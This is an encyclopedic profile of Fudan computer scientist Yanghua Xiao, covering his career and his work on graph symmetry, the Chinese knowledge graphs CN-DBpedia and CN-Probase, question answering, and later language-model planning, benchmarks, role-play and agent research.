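# Yanghua Xiao: career and research at Fudan University

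## Who is Yanghua Xiao, and how did his career at Fudan develop?

Yanghua Xiao (肖仰华) is a professor of computer science at Fudan University in Shanghai, where he heads the Knowledge Works Lab (知识工场). He works on knowledge graphs, which are stores of facts that a computer can search and combine, and more recently on large language models. His group's best-known product is CN-DBpedia, a general encyclopedic knowledge graph in Chinese. By August 2017 it covered more than 16 million things and 210 million relations, according to *百科知识图谱构建*, a set of slides by lab member Bo Xu (2017). Xiao studied networks before turning to knowledge graphs, and he has worked at Fudan since his doctorate.

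A knowledge graph stores facts as a network whose nodes are things and whose labelled links are the relations between them. Each particular thing, such as a person, a city or a film, is an entity. A triple is one fact written as subject, relation and object, such as (Fudan University, located in, Shanghai) or (Shanghai, located in, China). A program can follow these two links to infer that Fudan is in China, even though nobody entered that fact. A taxonomy is a network of "is a" relations, which link entities to concepts and narrower concepts to broader ones. For example, Fudan University is a university, and a university is an educational institution. With the taxonomy added, a search for educational institutions in China will find Fudan.

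A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and generate language. Such models use a design called the transformer, according to the survey *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025). During training, they pick up knowledge of the world, which is stored in the network's numerical weights. An editor can find and correct the triple about Fudan and Shanghai in a knowledge graph, but no single weight in a language model corresponds to that triple.

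### Posts, visits and awards

The fullest account of Xiao's career is *肖仰華*, his entry in the user-edited Chinese encyclopedia Baidu Baike, but it needs careful reading. It gives two undated totals for his papers, one of more than 150 and one of 30. The lower figure appears beside talks from 2011 and 2012, so it probably dates from about then. A Peking University notice for a talk he gave in 2016 gives a total of more than 70, and the bibliographic database csauthors.net, on its page *Yanghua Xiao*, lists at least 237 papers from 2008 to 2024. These figures are consistent with a total that grew over time, but the Baidu Baike entry may also mix his past and current posts without dating them.

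According to Baidu Baike, Xiao received his doctorate from Fudan in 2009 and stayed on to teach, first as a lecturer, then as an associate professor, and from 2017 as a professor. That entry is the only source for both years, but other records are consistent with them. *Emergence of Symmetry in Complex Networks* (Xiao, Xiong and colleagues, 2007) lists his affiliation as Fudan's Department of Computing and Information Technology, so he was at the university before he received his doctorate. The Peking University notice lists him as an associate professor in 2016.

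Xiao now holds a post in 计算与智能创新学院, literally the "innovation college of computing and intelligence". Fudan opened it on 31 January 2024 as one of four new engineering colleges, the university's newspaper reported (Zhao and Li, 2024, *四大新工科创新学院揭牌*). In the same issue, Fudan University (2024) set out the college's planned fields, which include the mathematical foundations of AI, the theory of intelligent computing, basic software for intelligent systems and robust intelligence. *复旦大学新工科六大创新学院悉数亮相* (2025) reports that in April 2025 the university presented new leadership for the college, by then one of six.

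The college's official English name remains unconfirmed. *Fudan University announces four new innovation colleges*, a China Daily report (Zhou, 2024), describes a school for "computing and intelligence", but Fudan's English-language staff page for another computing professor, *Xin Peng*, leaves the name in Chinese. The college most likely took over the staff of the older School of Computer Science (计算机科学技术学院), although this is inferred from staff listings and news items, not a founding document. According to the same staff page, Peng joined Fudan in 2006, and the university now lists him under the new college. In spring 2025, the news list of one Fudan University laboratory still used both the school's and the college's names. Baidu Baike still places Xiao in the old school.

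The table gives his posts with the best available dates. Those marked 2016 come from the Peking University notice.

| Role | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer, then associate professor, Fudan | From 2009; associate professor in 2016 | Past |
| Professor, Fudan | Since 2017 | Current |
| Head, Knowledge Works Lab | By 2016 | Current |
| Head, Graph Data Management Lab, Fudan | In 2016 | Unclear; Baidu Baike omits it |
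| Deputy director, Shanghai Internet Big Data Engineering Center | In 2016 | Past |
| Director, Shanghai Key Laboratory of Data Science | Unknown | Current according to Baidu Baike alone |
| Director, joint research centre for cognitive intelligence of Fudan and the company AISHU (爱数) | Unknown | Current according to Baidu Baike alone |
| Distinguished professor, Fudan's all-media research institute | Unknown | Current according to Baidu Baike alone |

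Two of his four visits abroad or to industry have support outside Baidu Baike. By 2016 he had been a visiting professor at the Human Genome Sequencing Center of Baylor College of Medicine in the United States, and a visiting researcher at Microsoft Research Asia. Though he is a database researcher, the Baylor visit fits some of his publications, which include a 2010 study of gene expression in glioblastoma, a brain tumour, and a 2013 program for aligning short stretches of DNA. Baidu Baike is the only source for his visits to the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Alibaba's DAMO Academy, and it gives no years. The 2016 notice mentions neither, so they may have come later.

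The information about his awards also comes from Baidu Baike. In 2010 the China Computer Federation (CCF), the country's main professional body for computing, nominated his dissertation for its prize. The entry also lists an Alibaba research fellowship and a nomination as outstanding young scientist from the Shanghai branch of the ACM, the international computing society. He is credited with two second-class natural science awards from the Ministry of Education and one from the CCF, all for research results, but the entry doesn't identify who shared them. It also lists four textbooks or monographs that he wrote or edited, without their titles. His textbook on knowledge graphs is *知识图谱：概念与技术* ("Knowledge Graphs: Concepts and Techniques").

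### The early research on graphs

Xiao began by studying mathematical graphs, which are nodes joined by links with no facts attached, and why real ones are so symmetric. A network is symmetric if some of its nodes can trade places without changing the pattern of links. Mathematicians call such a rearrangement an automorphism. For example, if a hub is joined to three outer nodes, those nodes can be arranged in 3! = 6 ways without altering the network, counting the arrangement that moves nothing. Almost all large graphs lack such symmetry, but B. D. MacArthur and J. W. Anderson found it across many real networks in *Symmetry and Self-Organization in Complex Systems* (2006). Xiao and three co-authors offered an explanation for this finding in a 2008 paper in *Physical Review E*.

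Xiao and colleagues proposed that nodes with the same number of links tend to link to the same targets, and named this the "similar linkage pattern". To look for it, they counted groups of nodes whose only link is to the same target. A map of the internet with 22,442 nodes contained 916 such groups, the largest with 343 members. A random graph of the same size contained 62, none with more than three members. The US power grid fits the pattern less clearly, because its random counterpart had more groups than the real grid (231 against 137), although the largest real group had nine members and the largest random one had three.

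They then built the tendency into the Barabási–Albert model, a standard account of network growth in which new nodes prefer to link to nodes that already have many links. Suppose a new node arrives with m links to place. Let T be the set of nodes to which existing nodes with m links already connect, and let kᵢ be the number of links that node i has. The chance that the newcomer chooses node i is then:

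- α · kᵢ/Σkⱼ + (1 − α)/|T|, if i belongs to T;
- α · kᵢ/Σkⱼ, if it does not.

When the parameter α is 1, a new node follows only the old preference for well-connected nodes. As α falls, it increasingly copies the links of similar nodes. If T is empty, the old rule applies. The model also lets m vary from one new node to the next, whereas the original fixes it. When the team lowered α from 1 to 0.1, the number of automorphisms in the simulated networks rose by several hundred orders of magnitude.

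So copying can produce symmetry on a large scale. It is harder to conclude that copying produced the symmetry of the internet or the power grid, because the simulations also produced some symmetry at α = 1, when many new nodes joined with a single link and the network grew like a tree. The authors acknowledged this other source of symmetry but treated it as a special case.

In a second 2008 paper, this time with MacArthur as a co-author, Xiao studied the smaller "skeleton" that remains after merging a network's interchangeable nodes. *A rigorous and efficient approach to finding and quantifying symmetries* (2021) cites both papers. In 2009 he and colleagues put symmetry to practical use, presenting a method at a database conference that uses it to index shortest paths. Automorphisms preserve distance, so once a program has computed the distance between two nodes, it can reuse the result for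 every pair that an automorphism maps them to, and it has less to store.

The next application was privacy. An organisation that releases a social network for research may replace the names with random numbers. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2010) warned in *k-symmetry model for identity anonymization in social networks* that this protects people poorly, because someone who knows a little about a person's connections can often identify that person from the pattern of links. They proposed altering the network before release until it is k-symmetric, meaning that every node has at least k − 1 others with which some automorphism can exchange it. Wentao Wu was the first author and Xiao the second.

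The earlier hub example shows how this protects people. Suppose Bo is the hub and his three friends, Ann, Cy and Eve, do not know one another. After the publisher removes the names, an attacker who knows that Bo has three friends can still identify him, because only one node has three links. Ann, Cy and Eve are already partly protected, because each could be any of the other three nodes. The publisher then adds an invented person, Di, and links Di to Ann, Cy and Eve. Bo and Di can now trade places without changing the network, and so can Ann, Cy and Eve. The smallest set of interchangeable nodes has two members, so the network is 2-symmetric. Even an attacker who knows all the links around Bo in the released network will find two nodes that match, and a guess between them is right half the time.

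For k = 3, the publisher would need to invent a second hub. Even k = 2 distorts the network, turning four people and three friendships into five people and six friendships. The protection covers only links, so if the publisher leaves ages or home towns attached to the nodes, an attacker can use those to tell Bo from Di.

Later work connected k-symmetry to a related guarantee, k-automorphism, which requires k − 1 automorphisms that each move every node, with no two sending the same node to the same place. *Preventing active re-identification attacks on social graphs via sybil subgraph obfuscation* (2020) proves that K-Match, an algorithm written for k-automorphism, also guarantees k-symmetry, because the k − 1 automorphisms map each node to k − 1 other nodes that are interchangeable with it.

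From 2013, Xiao's graph research turned to larger graphs. Some of it was on community search, which finds the closely connected group around a starting node, whereas the older task of community detection divides up an entire network. In 2013 he published a paper at the database conference SIGMOD, with Wanyun Cui as first author, on finding overlapping communities, which matter because one person can belong to a family, a workplace and a sports club at once. A second paper, at SIGMOD in 2014, was on local search, which explores outwards from the starting node and can avoid reading the whole graph. Other papers from those two years covered estimating distances in graphs of a billion nodes and splitting such graphs into parts that separate machines can hold.

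Working with a large knowledge graph required these skills, because it too has many millions of links, and answering a question with it means finding the right nodes and following the right links quickly. Xiao made this connection in a project that the National Natural Science Foundation of China approved in 2015, with 830,000 yuan in funding. The abstract, which the Chinese website 专知 reproduces under the title *面向大规模知识图谱的查询处理关键技术研究*, defines knowledge graphs as having "entities or concepts as the vertices and the semantic relationships as the edges". According to the abstract, the project would study how to model such graphs, answer queries on them and organise the data across machines. It also lists features that existing graph methods did not yet handle well, above all the mixture of different kinds of information in one graph.

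The symmetry research was harder to apply to knowledge graphs. An automorphism of a knowledge graph has to preserve the label on each link as well as the link itself, so fewer rearrangements qualify. Hiding identities also has little use in a resource meant to name things. But people from the earlier work did move to knowledge graphs. By 2016 Cui, the first author of both community-search papers, was also the first author of a system that Xiao's group built to answer questions from a knowledge graph.

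## How did he and the Knowledge Works Lab build Chinese knowledge graphs?

The Knowledge Works Lab existed by 2015, but its founding date is unclear. That year it organised a workshop on knowledge graphs with the Graph Data Management Lab, which Xiao directed, and the Shanghai Internet Big Data Engineering Center. In its announcement, Fudan University said the subject mattered because computers need background knowledge to understand text and because knowledge graphs had already proved valuable in search. Google had popularised knowledge graphs in 2012 by using one in its search engine.

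Chinese had far fewer knowledge graphs than English, but other groups had built some before Xiao's did. *Zhishi.me* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2011) extracted facts from the three largest Chinese encyclopedias, Baidu Baike, Hudong Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, and linked entries that describe the same thing. The resulting graph had more than 5 million entities. *XLore* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2013), from Tsinghua University, added English Wikipedia to the same three sources to build a bilingual graph of 7.9 million entities. The earliest dated release of CN-DBpedia, the graph built by Xiao's group, is from July 2015.

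### How CN-DBpedia works

*CN-DBpedia* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2017) aimed to avoid the weaknesses of earlier systems, which took a lot of human labour to build and then went out of date. Bo Xu was the first of the paper's seven authors and Xiao the last. The others included Wanyun Cui and Jiaqing Liang, who was also the first author of the group's paper on updating.

Encyclopedias are convenient sources because each page covers one entity in a standard layout. Xu's 2017 slides describe a separate extractor for each part of the page, including the summary, the editors' tags and the infobox, a table of attributes and values that supplies the most facts.

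These facts need cleaning because editors use different names for the same attribute and sometimes put a list in a single value, such as the seven names in Fudan's "notable alumni" field. The program merges attribute names that mean the same thing, such as two Chinese phrases for "English name". To decide whether to split a value, it scores each possible split, adding 1 for each part that is an entity and subtracting 1 for each part that isn't. It makes a split only if the score is above 1.1. If all seven alumni have entries, the split scores 7 and yields seven triples. Splitting a film title at its comma would score −2 if neither half is an entity, so the title would stay whole.

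It is less clear how the team combined its encyclopedias. *CN-Probase* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists the same three sources as Zhishi.me, while *How to Keep a Knowledge Base Synchronized with Its Encyclopedia Source* (Liang, Zhang and Xiao, 2017) names only Baidu Baike. Wu, Wang and colleagues write in *Knowledge Graph Construction from Multiple Online Encyclopedias* that CN-DBpedia fuses the three sites' content, whereas Zhishi.me preserves each site's version. They also complain that the CN-DBpedia publications don't explain the fusion, which makes the system hard to reproduce. They were presenting a rival graph, but they made a similar complaint about the original Zhishi.me, which some of them had helped to build.

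Next, each entity needs a type, such as actor or city. To avoid designing a new hierarchy of types, or ontology, the team reused the one from DBpedia, a knowledge graph extracted from Wikipedia. For example, the Chinese entry for the singer and actor Andy Lau (刘德华) matches an English one that DBpedia already classes as a person, an artist, an actor and a musical artist, so the program copies those types to the Chinese entry. For entries without an English match, the team trained a classifier on the matched entries to predict types from an entry's attributes, tags and text.

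Some copied types are wrong because DBpedia has gaps and the matching is imperfect. To find bad training examples, the team's method splits the examples into several parts, trains several classifiers on all but one part, and uses them to predict the types in the remaining part. It can drop an example when most of the classifiers' predictions disagree with its label, or only when all of them do.

The program can also infer types from single sentences. A sentence that gives Lau's date of birth shows only that he is a person, one about a film role shows that he is an actor, and one about his best-known song shows that he is a singer. The program then chooses the highest-scoring combination of types that meets two constraints: an entity can't have two types that exclude each other, and an entity that isn't a person can't be an actor.

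Infoboxes leave out many facts that the text of an entry contains. Take the sentence 刘德华（Andy Lau），1961年9月27日出生于中国香港。 ("Andy Lau was born on 27 September 1961 in Hong Kong, China.") It becomes a triple as follows:

1. The program takes Lau as the subject, because the page is about him.
2. It cuts the sentence into 14 words and punctuation marks.
3. An extractor for "place of birth" labels each of them 1 if it belongs to the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Only 中国 (China) and 香港 (Hong Kong) get a 1.
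4. The program joins those two words and stores the triple (刘德华, place of birth, 中国香港).

Other extractors search the same sentence for his English name and date of birth. Experts had to specify which features of a word older extractors used. Newer ones use a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that processes a sentence word by word and learns useful features from examples.

Tags contain facts too, and Xu worked on a way to extract them, using examples from the English DBpedia. The tag "Jay Chou albums" implies that everything under it is an album and that the artist is Jay Chou. To find the facts f that define a category c, his method computes:

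score(c, f) = P(f | c) × P(c | f)

Here P(f | c) is the share of the category's members that have all the facts, and P(c | f) is the share of entities with those facts that belong to the category. Suppose the category has 10 albums, 9 of which have both facts recorded, and 12 entities in the whole graph have both. The score is 9/10 × 9/12 = 0.675. A perfect definition would score 1 in a complete graph, but real graphs are incomplete, so the method accepts any definition that scores above a lower threshold. It can then add the missing facts to the tenth album and the missing category tag to the other three entities.

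### Keeping the facts current

Crawling an encyclopedia with tens of millions of pages takes one machine more than a month, and a site may block a crawler that visits too often. Liang and colleagues therefore limited their system to 1,000 page visits a day and tried to visit entries likely to have changed.

The system starts from names in news headlines, popular searches and online discussions. It updates the entries for those names, then follows their links to related entries. When Donald Trump became president, for instance, the facts about his wife changed as well, though the news mentioned her much less. New entities go to the front of the queue. The system ranks the rest by the number of edits it expects since its last visit:

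expected edits = predicted edits per week × weeks since the last visit

A page that changes about once every two weeks and was last visited ten weeks ago has a value of 5. It comes before a page that changes twice a week and was last visited a week ago, which has a value of 2.

The prediction uses eight features, including the page's age, length, number of views and number of links. Fewer than 8% of 94,873 Baidu Baike pages fitted the assumption of a simpler method, that each page changes at a constant average rate. In a test on 687 linked pages, 19 of the predictor's top 20 changed within a month, compared with 17 of the top 20 ranked by past edits alone and 8 of 20 in random order.

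In use, the system found a newer version of the page on 68.7% of its 1,000 visits, including 46 of the first 50. This shows that it chooses pages well, but Liang and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that it could keep most of the graph up to date. In a random sample of 86 entries, three had changed in the previous month. If that small sample is typical, more than 500,000 of CN-DBpedia's 16 million entries change every month, and the system can visit only about 30,000 a month.

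### Size and use

The first and last rows of the table come from Xu's slides, and the middle row from Chen and colleagues.

| Date | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | Over 9 million | Over 67 million |
| 20 May 2017 | 15,990,349 | 132 million triples, listed separately from 20 million tags and 8 million summaries |
| August 2017 | Over 16 million | Over 210 million |

The totals for relations include more than ordinary facts. Of the 67 million relations in 2015, about 41 million came from infoboxes, nearly 20 million were tags, and most of the rest were summaries. Zhishi.me had far fewer infobox facts in 2011, about 2.5 million from its three encyclopedias, partly because the encyclopedias were smaller then. Baidu Baike, for example, had only about 3.2 million articles.

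Other programs can query CN-DBpedia through an API. Xu and colleagues reported 164 million calls in their 2017 paper, and Xu's slides from August of that year list more than 350 million. These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure accuracy or how many programs use the API, since a single program can make millions of calls.

The lab also used the graph to build a captcha, a test that distinguishes people from machines. The captcha relied on reading-comprehension questions because machines were then weak at understanding language. Large language models have since removed that weakness.

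For the next version, described in *CN-DBpedia2*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2019) extracted more candidate facts from the text descriptions of entities already in the graph. Because the extractor makes mistakes, they had crowd workers verify the candidates. According to the abstract, only facts with high confidence entered the new version. Xu was again the first author and Xiao the last.

### CN-Probase

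CN-DBpedia's types come from an ontology designed for English. The lab built a much finer taxonomy, CN-Probase, from Chinese material. The CN-Probase paper lists Jindong Chen and Ao Wang first, with Xiao as corresponding author and Liang as another co-author. Chen and colleagues generated as many "is a" relations as they could and then filtered out the bad ones.

They began with the short descriptions in brackets that encyclopedias use to distinguish people with the same name. One describes a person as "Ant Financial chief strategy officer". The program has to separate the job from the company, which is harder in Chinese because there are no spaces between words. It measures how strongly neighbouring words x and y belong together by their pointwise mutual information:

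PMI(x, y) = log [P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y))]

The program measures how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict. "Chief" is more strongly associated with "strategy officer" than with "Financial", so the program joins "chief" to "strategy officer" and records "chief strategy officer" as a concept the person belongs to. Text in brackets yielded nearly 2 million relations, with 96.2% precision.

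The team then used those relations to extract others. They served as training data, with more than 300,000 examples, for a neural network that generates concepts from an entry's summary. The team also compared them with infobox facts to find attributes that imply an "is a" relation. For instance, if an infobox gives Jay Chou's occupation as singer, he is a singer. The comparison produced 341 candidate attributes, from which people chose 12. Tags were simpler to use because most already name a concept.

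Three filters check the results, and a relation that fails any one of them is dropped:

- **Incompatible concepts.** Nothing is both a person and a book. If an entity has both labels, the program compares its attributes with those typical of each concept and removes the worse match.
- **Proper names.** "iPhone is an America" is wrong because America is a particular place, not a kind of thing. The program estimates how often a word acts as a name in ordinary text (s₁) and in the taxonomy (s₂), then combines them as s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂). With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.8. It removes the relation if the score is above a set threshold.
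- **Word structure.** An "educational institution" is an institution, not an education. One rule removes such errors, and another rejects 184 words that name topics, such as "politics".

The finished taxonomy had 15.1 million entities, 270,000 concepts and 32.9 million "is a" relations. The team checked a random sample of 2,000 relations by hand across the taxonomies they compared. They estimated the new taxonomy's precision at about 95%, so about 1.6 million of its relations would be wrong. An older Chinese taxonomy built from tags alone was slightly more precise, at 97.6%, but had only 1.3 million relations.

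The comparison also supports the decision to start from Chinese sources. The team used Google Translate to translate Probase, an English taxonomy from Microsoft, and filtered the result, but the translated version's precision was only 54.5%.

### Answering questions with KBQA

People who want a fact from a knowledge graph usually don't know how to write a database query, so Cui, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *KBQA*, built a system that turns ordinary questions into queries. Cui's co-authors included Wei Wang (汪卫), a Fudan professor of data management who also worked on CN-Probase, and Haixun Wang, then at Facebook. According to Fudan University, Haixun Wang had earlier led research on semantic search and graph data at Microsoft Research Asia. The published tests were in English, but the lab also offered a Chinese question-answering demo that used CN-DBpedia.

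The main difficulty is that people ask for the same fact in many ways. KBQA handles this by treating the whole question as a template and replacing only the entity with its concept, so "How many people are there in Honolulu?" becomes "How many people are there in $city?" Matching on a keyword would miss this question, which is about population but doesn't contain the word. Matching on "how many people" would also pick up "How many people visit New York each year?", which isn't about population.

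The program learned its templates from 41 million questions and answers on the website Yahoo! Answers. Suppose someone has answered a question about Honolulu's population with "It's 390K". The program looks for a relation between Honolulu and 390K in the knowledge graph and finds "population". It uses Probase, which Haixun Wang helped to create, to replace "Honolulu" in the question with "city". Another figure for Honolulu might also happen to be 390K, but the same coincidence is unlikely for many cities. The program starts by treating all candidate relations for a template as equally likely, then repeatedly adjusts the probabilities to fit the full set of questions and answers, a procedure called expectation-maximization.

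When a new question q arrives, the program computes a probability for each possible answer v:

P(v | q) = Σ P(e | q) × P(t | q, e) × P(p | t) × P(v | e, p)

The sum runs over the possible entities e, templates t and relations p. For the Honolulu question, suppose the program gives the entity a probability of 1, its concept "city" 0.9, and the relation "population" 0.95 for that template. The graph has only one population figure for Honolulu, so the last factor is 1. The answer 390K then gets at least 1 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.855, so no other answer can score higher.

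Many relations take more than one link to express. In one of the graphs, the path marriage → person → name connects a person to their spouse. Including paths of up to three links raised the number of templates from about 467,000 to 27 million. KBQA can also break up a question such as "When was Barack Obama's wife born?" It first finds his wife, then looks up when Michelle Obama was born.

The table gives results on three public test sets. KBQA used DBpedia for the two QALD sets. Precision is the share of attempted questions that KBQA answered correctly, and recall is the share of all questions that it answered correctly.

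| Test set | Questions | Attempted | Right | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALD-5 | 50 | 8 | 8 | 100% | 16% |
| QALD-3 | 99 | 26 | 25 | 96% | 25% |
| WebQuestions | 2,032 | Not given | Not given | 85% | 22% |

KBQA's answers were very reliable, but it left most questions unanswered. It had the highest precision of the fully automatic systems on the QALD tests, but the KBQA paper's claim that it beat all other leading systems on those tests is too broad. On QALD-5, a system called Xser got 26 questions right, while KBQA got 8. On WebQuestions, KBQA's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.34, while three competitors scored between 0.39 and 0.44.

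KBQA handled only questions about a property of an entity, or chains of such questions, which made up just 12 of the 50 questions in QALD-5. It also struggled with rare wording and rare relations, as in a question about which military conflicts Lawrence of Arabia took part in. When the team checked 100 random templates that had occurred more than once, 67 led to the right relation and another 19 to a partly right one. The 100 most common templates were all correct.

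This makes KBQA more useful as the first stage of a larger system. When the team passed the questions KBQA couldn't answer to another program, SWIP, the two programs together answered 33% of the QALD-3 questions correctly, compared with 15% for SWIP alone. KBQA also took only 79 milliseconds per question, while two competitors took about 1 and 8 seconds.

### What is still online

In August 2026 the lab's website, hosted by Fudan University, still listed CN-DBpedia and CN-Probase. It also offered a visual browser for CN-DBpedia, a question-answering service and a tool that matches names in Chinese text to entities. According to the site, CN-Probase has more than 17 million entities, about 2 million more than in the 2019 paper, but the numbers of concepts and relations have hardly changed. CN-DBpedia is now also used to supply facts to a chatbot to reduce its hallucinations.

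## How did his research move to large language models and agents?

Xiao's group was working with large language models by early 2023. In *Distilling Script Knowledge from Large Language Models for Constrained Language Planning* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Yuan first posted on 9 May, some of its members tested how well such models plan everyday tasks. *Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper from that September, used 90,000 logs collected over six months from users of the group's own chatbot, so the chatbot was running by March at the latest.

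The lab kept its knowledge graphs and connected them to the new models. The chatbot that looks up facts in CN-DBpedia, for example, is a version of ChatGPT. A language model can handle a question in almost any wording, which KBQA couldn't, but on its own it has no record to check its answer against. If someone asks where Andy Lau was born, a chatbot of this kind can fetch the triple from the graph and turn it into a sentence. Fudan University presents the CN-DBpedia chatbot as a solution to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements, but it is only a partial one because the graph can't help with facts that are missing or out of date.

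The lab's undated list of tools also includes a Chinese and English chat model with around ten billion parameters, or adjustable weights. The lab designed it to be cheap to train and small enough to deploy easily. This is most likely CuteGPT, which was built by further training an English-oriented model on Chinese text. Other tools answer questions about documents and evaluate language models on more than 400 dimensions.

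### Planning and following instructions

Siyu Yuan, a student at Fudan's School of Data Science, led the planning research. Xiao was the seventh of eight authors, and the corresponding authors were Jiangjie Chen and Deqing Yang. The team used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Its plans for general goals such as "make a cake" were right 97% of the time, but accuracy fell to 69% when the goal included a constraint. For example, its recipe for a diabetic's cake contained sugar.

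The team's remedy was to generate more plans than it needed and filter them:

1. InstructGPT turns a general goal into specific ones, such as making a cake in a microwave or for a wedding.
2. It writes several plans for each specific goal.
3. A program converts the plans and goals into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar they are. It keeps a plan only if the plan is closer to its own goal than to the related ones. Plans that contain the words of the constraint get a bonus.

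If each plan has a probability p of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of K plans is right is 1 − pᴷ. With p = 0.31, two plans give 1 − 0.31² ≈ 0.90. In a test on 100 goals, the method raised accuracy from 69% to 95%. A simpler filter that kept only plans containing the constraint's words reached 93%, so most of the gain didn't depend on comparing meanings.

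Yuan and colleagues then used the method to produce CoScript, a set of 55,000 plans for training smaller models. A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on CoScript and given similar examples to consult, got 71% of the test goals right. That was slightly better than unfiltered InstructGPT, which has at least 175 billion parameters. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL 2023, a leading conference on language processing. Planning under constraints remained difficult for later models. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found that adding a one-sentence constraint to standard planning problems halved the performance of four reasoning models.

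Xiao had a more central role in the paper on complex instructions, as a corresponding author with Jiaqing Liang, who had earlier worked on CN-DBpedia. The student Qianyu He was first author. Their benchmark, CELLO, has 523 samples from nine kinds of task, including some in which a model must choose the next step in a query to CN-DBpedia. It scores answers on up to four criteria:

- **Length.** An answer of n words with a limit of l scores l/n if it is too long. If the limit is 100 words, an answer of 125 scores 0.8.
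- **Format.** This score averages two things: whether a program can read the answer in the required format, and what share of the format's expected keywords it contains.
- **Required phrases.** The score is the share of phrases demanded by the instruction that appear in the answer.
- **Use of the source text.** The score is the share of key phrases from the source that appear in the answer, multiplied by 1 minus the answer's overlap with the source. An answer with four of five key phrases and an overlap of 0.25 scores 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so copying the whole text doesn't pay.

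These rules avoid the biases of using another language model as the judge, but a correct paraphrase can lose points and a false sentence with the right keywords can gain them.

GPT-4 ranked first of 34 models with a score of 0.822, followed by GPT-3.5 with 0.794. CuteGPT ranked 20th with 0.553. Three models built on the same version of Llama 2 scored 0.309, 0.385 and 0.629, which showed how much the last stage of training mattered.

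### Role-playing characters

The third line of research concerns models that play characters from fiction. Xintao Wang, a Fudan student, led the work during an internship at the AI company StepFun, and Xiao was the last of 12 authors. Earlier collections of training dialogue mostly had only two speakers, and language models had invented much of the text. *CoSER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead used dialogue from 771 well-known books, from which Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted 29,798 conversations and 17,966 character profiles. The spoken lines come from the books, but Claude inferred some of the thoughts and actions from context, so these are less authentic than the speech.

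The team adapted an idea from the theatre director Konstantin Stanislavski, who trained actors by having them perform under specified circumstances. In training, a model receives a scene, the characters' profiles and one character's motivation, and learns to produce that character's lines. In the test, it plays each character in a scene in turn, without access to the other characters' private thoughts. Another language model then compares the result with the original scene and deducts points for flaws on four dimensions, including how faithful the characters are to the book.

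Wang and colleagues trained two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The larger one matched or beat GPT-4o on their own test and three others. It scored 93.47% on LifeChoice, which tests whether a model can predict a character's decisions, and 75.80% on InCharacter, which tests whether it reproduces a character's personality. Wang had led InCharacter and another CoSER author, Rui Xu, had led LifeChoice, so these tests weren't fully independent. The books are also famous enough that the models' earlier training may have included them, so memorization could partly explain good scores.

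However, human judges also ranked the larger CoSER model first, with a win rate of 86.9%, according to *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026). Wang and colleagues published the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and other researchers still use it. *ACTOR* (November 2026) used both the test and the smaller CoSER model for comparison. In one scene, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model had two characters repeat almost the same description of a handshake. The smaller CoSER model avoided this and produced a question about the design the characters were meant to discuss, but then drifted into general reassurance.

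### GenericAgent

An agent is a language model set up to carry out a task over many steps, usually with tools. *GenericAgent* (Liang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one that can operate a computer's browser, files and programs. Liang and Xiao led the project. Liang designed the core system and wrote most of the code, Xiao supervised and gave strategic guidance, and Jinyi Han led the writing. The work came from a joint laboratory of Fudan and the company Shenzhen Aquaintelling Technology, where Xiao is chief scientist and Liang is chief AI scientist. The code repository dates from 16 January 2026 and has an open-source licence, according to the software index ecosyste.ms (2026).

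At each step of a task, a model works from its context, which holds the instructions, descriptions of its tools and the record of the task so far. During long tasks, the context grows and the model has more trouble finding important details. To address this, GenericAgent aims to keep its context under 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while many agents rely on contexts of up to a million.

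It has only nine tools, including ones for running code, editing files, reading web pages and asking the user a question. Its memory has four layers:

- an index, always in the context, which records only that certain kinds of knowledge exist;
- facts that have proved reliable;
- written procedures and scripts for tasks it has done before;
- full records of past sessions.

The agent opens the lower layers only when it needs them. It is meant to add a fact or procedure to memory only after using it successfully, a rule the team calls "No Execution, No Memory".

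In one experiment, the agent carried out nine similar research tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub. The first took 7 minutes 30 seconds and 222,203 tokens, much of it trial and error. The agent then wrote down a procedure and refined it over the next four tasks. From the sixth task on, it used a script, and the ninth took 1 minute 38 seconds and 23,010 tokens.

The table compares GenericAgent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent. All three used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each cell gives the share of tasks completed correctly and the total number of tokens.

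| Test | GenericAgent | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following written procedures (SOP-Bench) | 100%; 2.08 million | 85%; 1.25 million | 100%; 2.64 million |
| Linked tasks (Lifelong AgentBench) | 100%; 241,000 | 75%; 814,000 | 70%; 1.45 million |
| Finance (RealFin) | 65%; 114,000 | 55%; 238,000 | 35%; 251,000 |

The token savings are large, but the tests look small. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of 5%, which would fit a test of only 20 tasks, and one web-browsing comparison used just ten. The results also don't fully support the paper's broader claim that using fewer tokens goes with better performance. On SOP-Bench, Claude Code used the fewest tokens and made the most mistakes. With a different model, MiniMax M2.7, OpenClaw scored 95% on that test and GenericAgent 90%, though OpenClaw used three times as many tokens.

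A separate experiment on memory also had mixed results. With no stored instructions, the agent completed 14% of tasks involving dangerous goods. The full written procedure (575 tokens) raised this to 52%, and a condensed version (165 tokens) raised it to 66%. Choosing the right rules evidently helped, but adding background to the condensed version, which lengthened it to 288 tokens, did not change the success rate.

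The context limit also works less well for Chinese text. The program can't count tokens exactly, so it assumes three characters per token and treats a 30,000-token limit as 90,000 characters. A Chinese character usually takes one or two tokens, so 90,000 characters could be 90,000 to 180,000 tokens. According to the paper, the context may overflow as a result.

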